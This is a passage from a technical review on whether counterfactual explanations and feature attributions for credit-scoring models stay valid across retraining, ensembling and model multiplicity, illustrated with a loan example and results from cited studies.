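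Whether counterfactuals survived depended heavily on the kind of change. On the breast cancer table, 94% of the counterfactuals from the APΔS method survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived retraining with a new seed. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, the figures were 96% and 50%. Small weight changes altered only about 1% of the networks' predictions on test rows, compared with 4.6% for new seeds and 4.9% for resampled rows. A guarantee that a counterfactual survives small weight changes is therefore weak evidence that it will survive retraining. Half of the counterfactuals can fail when fewer than 5% of ordinary predictions change, likely because a search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where small differences between models most easily flip a prediction.

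RobX was the most durable method, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving on every table and for every kind of change. It tests whether the model still approves the proposed row after adding random noise to it. If the row isn't stable enough, RobX moves it towards a nearby approved training row that passes the test. This should avoid the worst advice in the loan example, since most real rows have similar values of $a$ and $b$. But the applicant has to change more. On HELOC, a stricter stability threshold increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 with no gain in durability, so a lender could easily ask for more than is necessary.

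A survival rate can also be high when many proposals fail before retraining. On a wine quality table, the ROAR-LIME method had a survival rate of 93%, but only 73% of its proposals were valid for the original model, so 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after retraining.

All of these models were neural networks. For random forests, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Forel and colleagues that gives a probabilistic guarantee that a counterfactual will stay valid despite the randomness of retraining. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) goes further by optimising for the worst case over a set of similarly accurate models, which can belong to different families. This would suit a lender that might replace a neural network with boosted trees.

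### Plausibility, distance and durability

Plausible counterfactuals should be more likely to remain valid after retraining, because equally accurate models can differ more where real rows are scarce. Results from Pawelczyk and colleagues and from Black and colleagues fit this explanation.

But plausibility doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will survive retraining. One of the simpler methods Kostrzewa and Zięba tested, a nearest-neighbour search, should give plausible results because it borrows from real rows. It moved people about as far as the robust methods did, but its counterfactuals were 12 to 18 percentage points less durable on three of the four tables. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), the new method produced more plausible counterfactuals than a rival method on breast cancer data but had a worse robustness score. *Density-Guided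 Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that on three tables, giving more weight to dense regions of the data generally affected validity and distance less than adjusting the weights on those two goals directly.

A durable counterfactual needs a margin above the approval boundary as well as a plausible combination of features. In the loan example, raising both features by 1 makes the applicant completely ordinary but leaves her exactly on the boundary. If retraining also shifts the score needed for approval by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, half of all retrained models would refuse her. If she raised both features by 1.2 instead, she would score 0.2 with either set of weights, and only 2.3% would refuse her. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the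 user set such a margin, as the lowest acceptable average probability of approval across an ensemble of models.

How much more a durable counterfactual costs depends partly on how one measures distance. Raising both features by 1 looks more than twice as expensive as raising $a$ by 0.91 when one adds up the changes. A distance that takes the correlation into account is

$$\sqrt{(x'-x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x'-x)},$$

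where $\Sigma$ holds the features' variances and covariances. By this measure, raising $a$ alone costs 2.9 and raising both costs only 1.0. If the same step, such as paying off a loan, improves both features, the second measure is closer to the applicant's real effort. If each feature needs separate work, the first is closer. The correlation across applicants can't show which is the case.

Diffusion models offer a newer way to find plausible counterfactuals. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, add noise to an applicant's row and remove it in steps, nudging each step towards the desired decision and the original values. Categories have no gradients, so the method temporarily represents each categorical feature as proportions, such as 80% "owner"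 and 20% "tenant".

On four tables, 94% to 99% of the resulting counterfactuals were valid for the original model, compared with 57% to 73% for the method of Wachter and colleagues. They were closer to the data for the desired class by the study's main measure of plausibility, but two to six times as far from the original row as those from Wachter's method. The study also reports low "instability", but this measures whether two similar applicants receive similar counterfactuals, not whether the counterfactuals stay valid after retraining.

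Plausibility can also make a counterfactual less informative about the model. On LendingClub loan data, the classifier relied mainly on credit score and much less on the length of the loan. The diffusion method also changed the loan length to match successful applications, while the other methods tended to leave it unchanged. Its counterfactuals look more like real applications, but an applicant could wrongly conclude that the length of her loan was an important obstacle.

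### Training a model to have better counterfactuals

The methods so far accept the model as it is and search for better advice. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for some of the training rows. If $s$ is the model's score for the desired class, $x'$ a counterfactual and $x^+$ a real row from that class, the network minimises

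$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\bigl[s(x')-s(x^+)\bigr]+\lambda_2\,\ell(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)+\lambda_3\bigl[s(x')^2+s(x^+)^2\bigr].$$

The ordinary loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ rewards correct predictions. The term with $\lambda_1$ lowers the scores of counterfactuals and raises those of real rows, so the model approves unrealistic rows less easily. The row $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an unfinished counterfactual that has barely moved from its starting point, and the model must still give it the original label. The last term stops the scores from growing too large.

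In the loan example, the $\lambda_1$ term would help correct the lopsided weights. The first model's counterfactual is at $a = -0.09$ and $b = -1$, while the average applicant who deserves approval is at about 0.79 on both features. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the difference on that feature, which is 0.88 for $a$ and 1.79 for $b$. The weight on $b$ therefore rises about twice as fast as the weight on $a$, which shrinks the gap between them.

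Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. The table below compares it with ordinary training on the four real tabular datasets. Implausibility is the average distance between the counterfactuals and real rows of the desired class. The third column shows the change in the counterfactuals' distance from the original row when the search is not allowed to change age.

| Table | Change in implausibility | Change in distance, age fixed | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary to new |
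|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −0.2% | −4% | 99% to 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% to 100% |
| Credit card defaults | −10% | +18% | 100% to 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% to 94% |

The first two changes for Adult income are not statistically significant. The fall in validity is a drawback, because the search no longer found a change that would reverse the decision in more than a quarter of the credit card cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more, and that a valid counterfactual can require too large a change to be useful. That may be true, but the lender still has to give those applicants some explanation.

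The method is also meant to make the model rely less on features that people can't change. The model's sensitivity to age fell to zero on the credit card table but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, where ordinary accuracy also fell substantially. The main experiments did not test whether counterfactuals remain valid after retraining. The loan example suggests they might, because the training term pushes collinear features towards similar weights, but confirming this would require a test with new seeds and resampled rows.

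### Who should bear the cost of durability

Longer distances mean more work for applicants, and some groups may be affected more than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) studied this in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, using logistic regression and small neural networks. Each run generated advice from one model and then trained a set of similarly accurate replacements on new data. Under stricter durability requirements, the advice directed people towards regions where favourable outcomes clearly dominate, which tend to reflect the majority's behaviour. This leaves members of smaller groups with fewer options and widens existing disparities between groups.

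Ganesh and colleagues object to making applicants prepare for any replacement model the lender might pick. They propose that the lender choose a model that keeps earlier advice valid. Suppose each of five candidate models independently has a 70% chance of approving a particular applicant who followed her advice. The chance that at least one of them approves her is 99.8%. But the lender has to choose one model for everybody. If the share of earlier advice that stays valid averages 70% across models, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the share under the best of five will be about 76% on average. Choosing among models reduces the applicants' burden but won't replace durable advice unless the candidates differ a lot.

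Keeping a model so that earlier advice stays valid can also preserve the model's errors. A lender that told applicants to raise $a$ by 0.91 could honour that advice by keeping the model with weights 1.1 and −0.1, but it would also keep the spurious negative weight on $b$. It could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within a set period, whatever the new model predicts. That would protect the applicants without constraining the choice of model, but the lender would bear the risk that its advice was bad.

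## Averaging explanations over many models

If a lender uses one model for years, its explanations reflect the random effects of a single training run for all that time. Training many models and averaging their explanations cancels most of these effects, which makes the explanation much more repeatable. However, the averaged explanation describes the average of the models, which may not be the model that made the decision.

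### What an averaged attribution explains

Suppose again that half of all training runs give feature $b$ a weight of 1.1 and the other half −0.1, when the true weight is 0.5. A single run has a 50% chance of giving the wrong sign. The average over 25 independent runs is negative only if at most two runs give 1.1, which happens in about one in 100,000 sets of 25. In general, averaging over $M$ independent runs divides an attribution's standard deviation by $\sqrt M$.

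For Shapley values, this average has an exact meaning. Let $\bar f$ be the model whose output is the average of the outputs of $f_1,\dots,f_M$. With the same background rows for every model, the value $v(S)$ for $\bar f$ is the average of the values for the members. The Shapley formula only subtracts such values and adds them up with fixed weights, so

$$\phi_i(\bar f)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_k).$$

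Averaging the explanations therefore gives the explanation of the average model. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) credits this observation to Shaikhina and colleagues, who also reported how much each attribution varied between models. The same result holds for gradients and integrated gradients.

The equality holds only if the ensemble averages its outputs on the scale that the attributions explain. Suppose two models give an applicant log-odds of default of 0 and 4, which are probabilities of 50% and 98%. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, a probability of 88%, while averaging the probabilities gives 74%. If the lender's ensemble averages probabilities, the averaged log-odds attributions explain a different ensemble, the one that predicts 88%.

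Taking absolute values before averaging also breaks the equality. If one model has a weight of 0.6 on $b$ and another has −0.6, the average model has a weight of 0 on $b$, but the average absolute contribution at $b = 1$ is 0.6.

A lender that deploys the average model can give applicants the averaged attribution as a faithful explanation. If it deploys only one member, the averaged attribution can be badly wrong. For example, the model with weights of 1.1 and −0.1 refuses the applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The averaged attribution assigns contributions of 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, a score that would have got him the loan. It also counts $b$ against him, although $b$ slightly helped him.

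### Voting and abstaining

A selective ensemble predicts by a vote among its models and abstains if the vote is too close. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, train $n$ models and count the votes for the two most popular classes. The ensemble returns the winner only if a two-sided binomial test rejects a 50–50 split at level $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an ensemble of ten models needs a vote of at least 9 to 1, and one of twenty needs at least 15 to 5. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

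A selective ensemble returns a class other than the one most training runs would choose with probability at most $\alpha$. On German Credit, 24 single networks with different seeds disagreed on 57% of the test rows. Selective ensembles of ten models never contradicted one another, but they abstained on 29% of rows, and ensembles of twenty abstained on 16.5%. On Taiwanese credit data, single networks disagreed on 8% of rows, and ensembles of twenty abstained on 2.3%.

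These results count an abstention as agreeing with either decision. But if 80% of training runs would refuse an applicant, an ensemble of twenty has about an 80% chance of refusing her and a 20% chance of abstaining. With two such ensembles, about a third of the time one would refuse her and the other would leave the decision to staff.

Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can make the same decision on every input and have unrelated gradients almost everywhere, so gradient-based explanations can differ even when decisions agree. They take any bounded, piecewise smooth function and shift it up wherever the decision should be yes and down wherever it should be no, which doesn't affect the slopes. The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions, since two models with the same probabilities everywhere would have the same gradients too.

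On German Credit, the gradients of single networks shared only 27% of their top five features for the same applicant, compared with 20% for two random applicants and the same network. Averaging gradients over larger ensembles steadily increased agreement for the same applicant. However, an averaged gradient explains the ensemble's average score, which can disagree with its majority vote. If nine networks give an approval probability of 55% and the tenth gives 0%, the vote is 9 to 1 for approval, but the average probability is 49.5%.

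### Cheaper ensembles of neural networks

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, measured how many networks must be averaged to get consistent explanations. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. They built 50 ensembles from separate sets of networks and compared the explanations from every pair of ensembles. Two explanations matched if they had the same top five features with the same signs.

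With plain gradients on Give Me Some Credit, the median chance of a match rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of twenty. On HELOC, raising the match rate from about 0% to 40% took twelve networks.

Ley and colleagues also tried two ways to get more from each trained network. One adds random noise to a network's weights many times and averages the altered copies' outputs. The other trains a curved, low-loss path between two networks and adds networks from along that path to the ensemble. Together, the two methods reached 40% on HELOC with only two trained endpoints. The next table shows match rates for DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

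| Table | Single networks | Average of four | Four, with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult income | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Credit card defaults | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Averaging over four networks improved agreement on every table, but many applicants still got different lists. Ley and colleagues trained the networks without weight decay or dropout because they wanted diverse explanations. A lender that uses these methods may start with better agreement and gain less from averaging.

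Adding noise to the weights averages over noisy copies of a single network, much as SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input. This can make explanations more alike without adding information from other training runs. In some tests, the similarity kept rising while accuracy fell, so Ley and colleagues chose noise levels that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the lender deploys the ensemble, every copy also adds computation to each prediction.

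### DASH and the number of models

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) is a procedure for boosted trees that Caraker and colleagues propose as a remedy for unstable rankings of collinear features. It has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the columns.
2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 of these that rely on different features, starting with the most accurate and repeatedly adding the model least like those already chosen.
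4. Compute SHAP values for each chosen model and average them, keeping the signs.
5. Report how much each feature's SHAP values vary between models, relative to its importance.

The next table compares the earlier stability figures for the best of 30 tuned models with those for DASH and for plain seed averaging, which uses 30 models that differ only in their seeds.

| Data | Best of 30 | Seed averaging | DASH |
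|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the benefit comes from averaging independent models, and the selection in step 3 adds little. On the superconductor data, simply averaging the most accurate models did better than DASH, at 0.976. DASH took about 3.2 times as long as choosing the best of 30 models, or 140 seconds per repetition on the simulated data. The extra time would matter little to lenders that retrain a few times a year.

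Averaging removes much less of the variation that comes from the data, because all models trained on the same rows share the chance patterns in those rows. In the experiment that crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds, DASH cut the variation due to the model seed by 86% but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%.

Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the number of models. Averaging over $M$ models changes the chance of putting two features in the wrong order from the earlier $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$ to about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Delta$ is again the average gap between their attributions and $\sigma$ its standard deviation between single models. Keeping this chance below 5% requires

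$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

A gap of 0.5 standard deviations requires 11 models, and a gap of 0.15 requires about 120. The paper suggests estimating the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ from five pilot models, but the standard error of that estimate is about 0.45, so five models are too few to distinguish these two cases.

According to the paper's summary, averaging over at least 25 models reduces the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. By the formula, this requires a gap of at least 0.47 standard deviations. But in the paper's own simulations, the rate for correlated features was 3.1% to 3.8% with 25 models and 16% to 19% with single models. For the hardest pair in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It reportedly fell to 0% with 50 models, where the formula gives 14%, possibly because the test had only 50 models to draw from.

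Adding more models cannot settle the order of two equally important features, so Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. Which features count as tied then depends on the number of models. A gap of 0.05 standard deviations will usually count as a tie with 25 models, but only about half the time with 1,600. A lender that wants to treat small differences as ties would do better to set a minimum gap that matters to applicants.

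### Keeping only the comparisons on which good models agree

Laberge and colleagues object that an average always produces a full ranking, even where good models disagree. They trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had exactly symmetric roles. The averaged SHAP values ranked $x_2$ (4.65) above $x_1$ (3.90), but the network with the second-lowest error ranked $x_1$ first.

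Laberge and colleagues instead keep a statement only if it holds in every model with a loss below some tolerance. They first drop any feature whose contribution doesn't have the same sign in all of these models, then rank one remaining feature above another only if it ranks higher in every model. The result is a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no ranking. In the simulation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rank above $x_3$, but neither ranks above the other.

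For some model families, software can check every good model without training each one. Laberge and colleagues handle random forests by training 1,000 trees and considering all forests made of at least $m$ of them. They choose $m$ so that even the worst of these forests stays within the tolerance. Because Shapley values are linear, the lowest contribution a feature can have in any of these forests is the average of its $m$ lowest contributions among the trees.

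A partial order never contradicts the ranking from averaged SHAP values if all the averaged models are within the tolerance. If the deployed model is within the tolerance, every statement in the partial order is true of that model, which averaging does not guarantee.

However, the partial order may leave out the main reasons. In the two-feature example with true weights of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.036 in added error lets either weight range from about −0.11 to 1.11. Because each weight can be positive or negative, both features disappear from the explanation for the row $a = b = 1$, even though together they raise the score by 0.81 to 1.19 in every model within the tolerance. A lender could keep that information by treating collinear features as a group.

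Laberge and colleagues also modelled the COMPAS scores of two men, a 22-year-old Black man and a 54-year-old white man with a longer criminal record. The best-fitting model predicted 4.9 for the younger man and 2.5 for the older one, and race accounted for part of the gap. When they included models with a loss up to 2% higher, some of these gave race the opposite sign, so race dropped out of the explanation. Age remained the most important factor in all of them. The data therefore allow explanations that don't depend on the younger man being Black. Since this doesn't show whether COMPAS itself uses race, an auditor should not conclude from the missing feature that it doesn't.

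### Training one model so that explainers agree

Disagreement between explainers on a single model calls for a different approach. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, reduce it by changing how they train the model. In effect, their network minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\bigl[1-\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)-(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr],$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the input gradient and integrated gradients for the row, $s$ is the correlation between their rankings and $p$ the correlation between their values. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement.

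On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks became less accurate but still beat logistic regression.

This is probably because the penalty makes the network more nearly linear around each row. The network can most easily match the average slope along a path to the slope at its end by keeping the slope constant. On a linear model, Shapley values also exactly predict the effect of removing any set of features. Consensus training may therefore produce models that are easier to explain faithfully. Researchers could check this by measuring infidelity before and after consensus training.

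The agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because training directly optimizes for it. Two explainers can also miss the same behavior. If a model's output equals $a$ up to 1.01 and then jumps to 5, both gradient methods give a slope of 1 at $a = 1$ and miss the jump. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

Agreement between explainers does not reduce spurious sensitivity either. Consider two linear models, one with weights of 1.1 and −0.1 and the other with weights of −0.1 and 1.1. Because both are linear, the gradient methods agree perfectly on each model, but the explanations for the two models still give an applicant opposite reasons.

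### Averages that no model follows

An average is a poor summary when the models fall into distinct groups, as Bensmail reported for two tables. If a feature adds 0.3 to an applicant's score in half of the models and subtracts 0.3 in the other half, its average contribution is zero, even though it matters in every model. Reporting the spread, or a separate average for each group, would show the split.

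The problem is more likely when models can learn different interactions. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH had a stability of 0.887 when the data included curves and interactions, compared with 0.977 when the data were linear. Caraker and colleagues suggest that averaging models with different functional forms adds noise. By linearity, the averaged explanation is still exact for the average model, but that model may work differently from all of its members.

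Using the median instead of the mean protects against a few faulty models, but it requires about 57% more models for the same stability if attributions are normally distributed across models. Medians also don't explain the average model, because they need not add up to its prediction. For example, if three models each predict 1, and each prediction is attributed entirely to a different one of three features, every feature's median contribution is 0, so the medians add up to 0 instead of the average prediction of 1.

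Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average even more dissimilar explanations, which come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. They use a different explainer for each model and scale every attribution to length 1. If one model predicts the other class, they reverse the signs of its attribution so that all three refer to the same class. The scaling discards how strongly each model responds, and the three explainers measure different quantities, so the linearity argument doesn't apply and the result is not the Shapley attribution of any of the three models or of their average. Vascotto and colleagues consider it desirable that disagreement shrinks a feature's score towards zero, but a reader can't distinguish such a feature from one that all three models ignore.

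### Shortcuts that every model shares

Averaging removes differences between models but keeps any shortcut they all share. If every model relies on the number of calls from the collections department, that column's averaged attribution will be large and vary little. DASH's diagnostics would probably class the column among the "robust drivers", a partial order would rank it at or near the top, and it would not cause a selective ensemble to abstain. All of these methods would make the shortcut look more trustworthy than a single explanation does.

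DASH's column sampling helps slightly, because many trees cannot use the shortcut column and must use others. But the accuracy filter keeps models that predict well on data where the shortcut still works, so it favours models that rely on the shortcut.

When only some runs learn a shortcut, its contribution varies widely between models. If 30% of models give a column a contribution of 1.0 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The large spread is a useful warning for an auditor. An auditor who saw only the average would underestimate the deployed model's reliance on the column if that model is one of the 30%, and would infer reliance that doesn't exist if it is one of the others.
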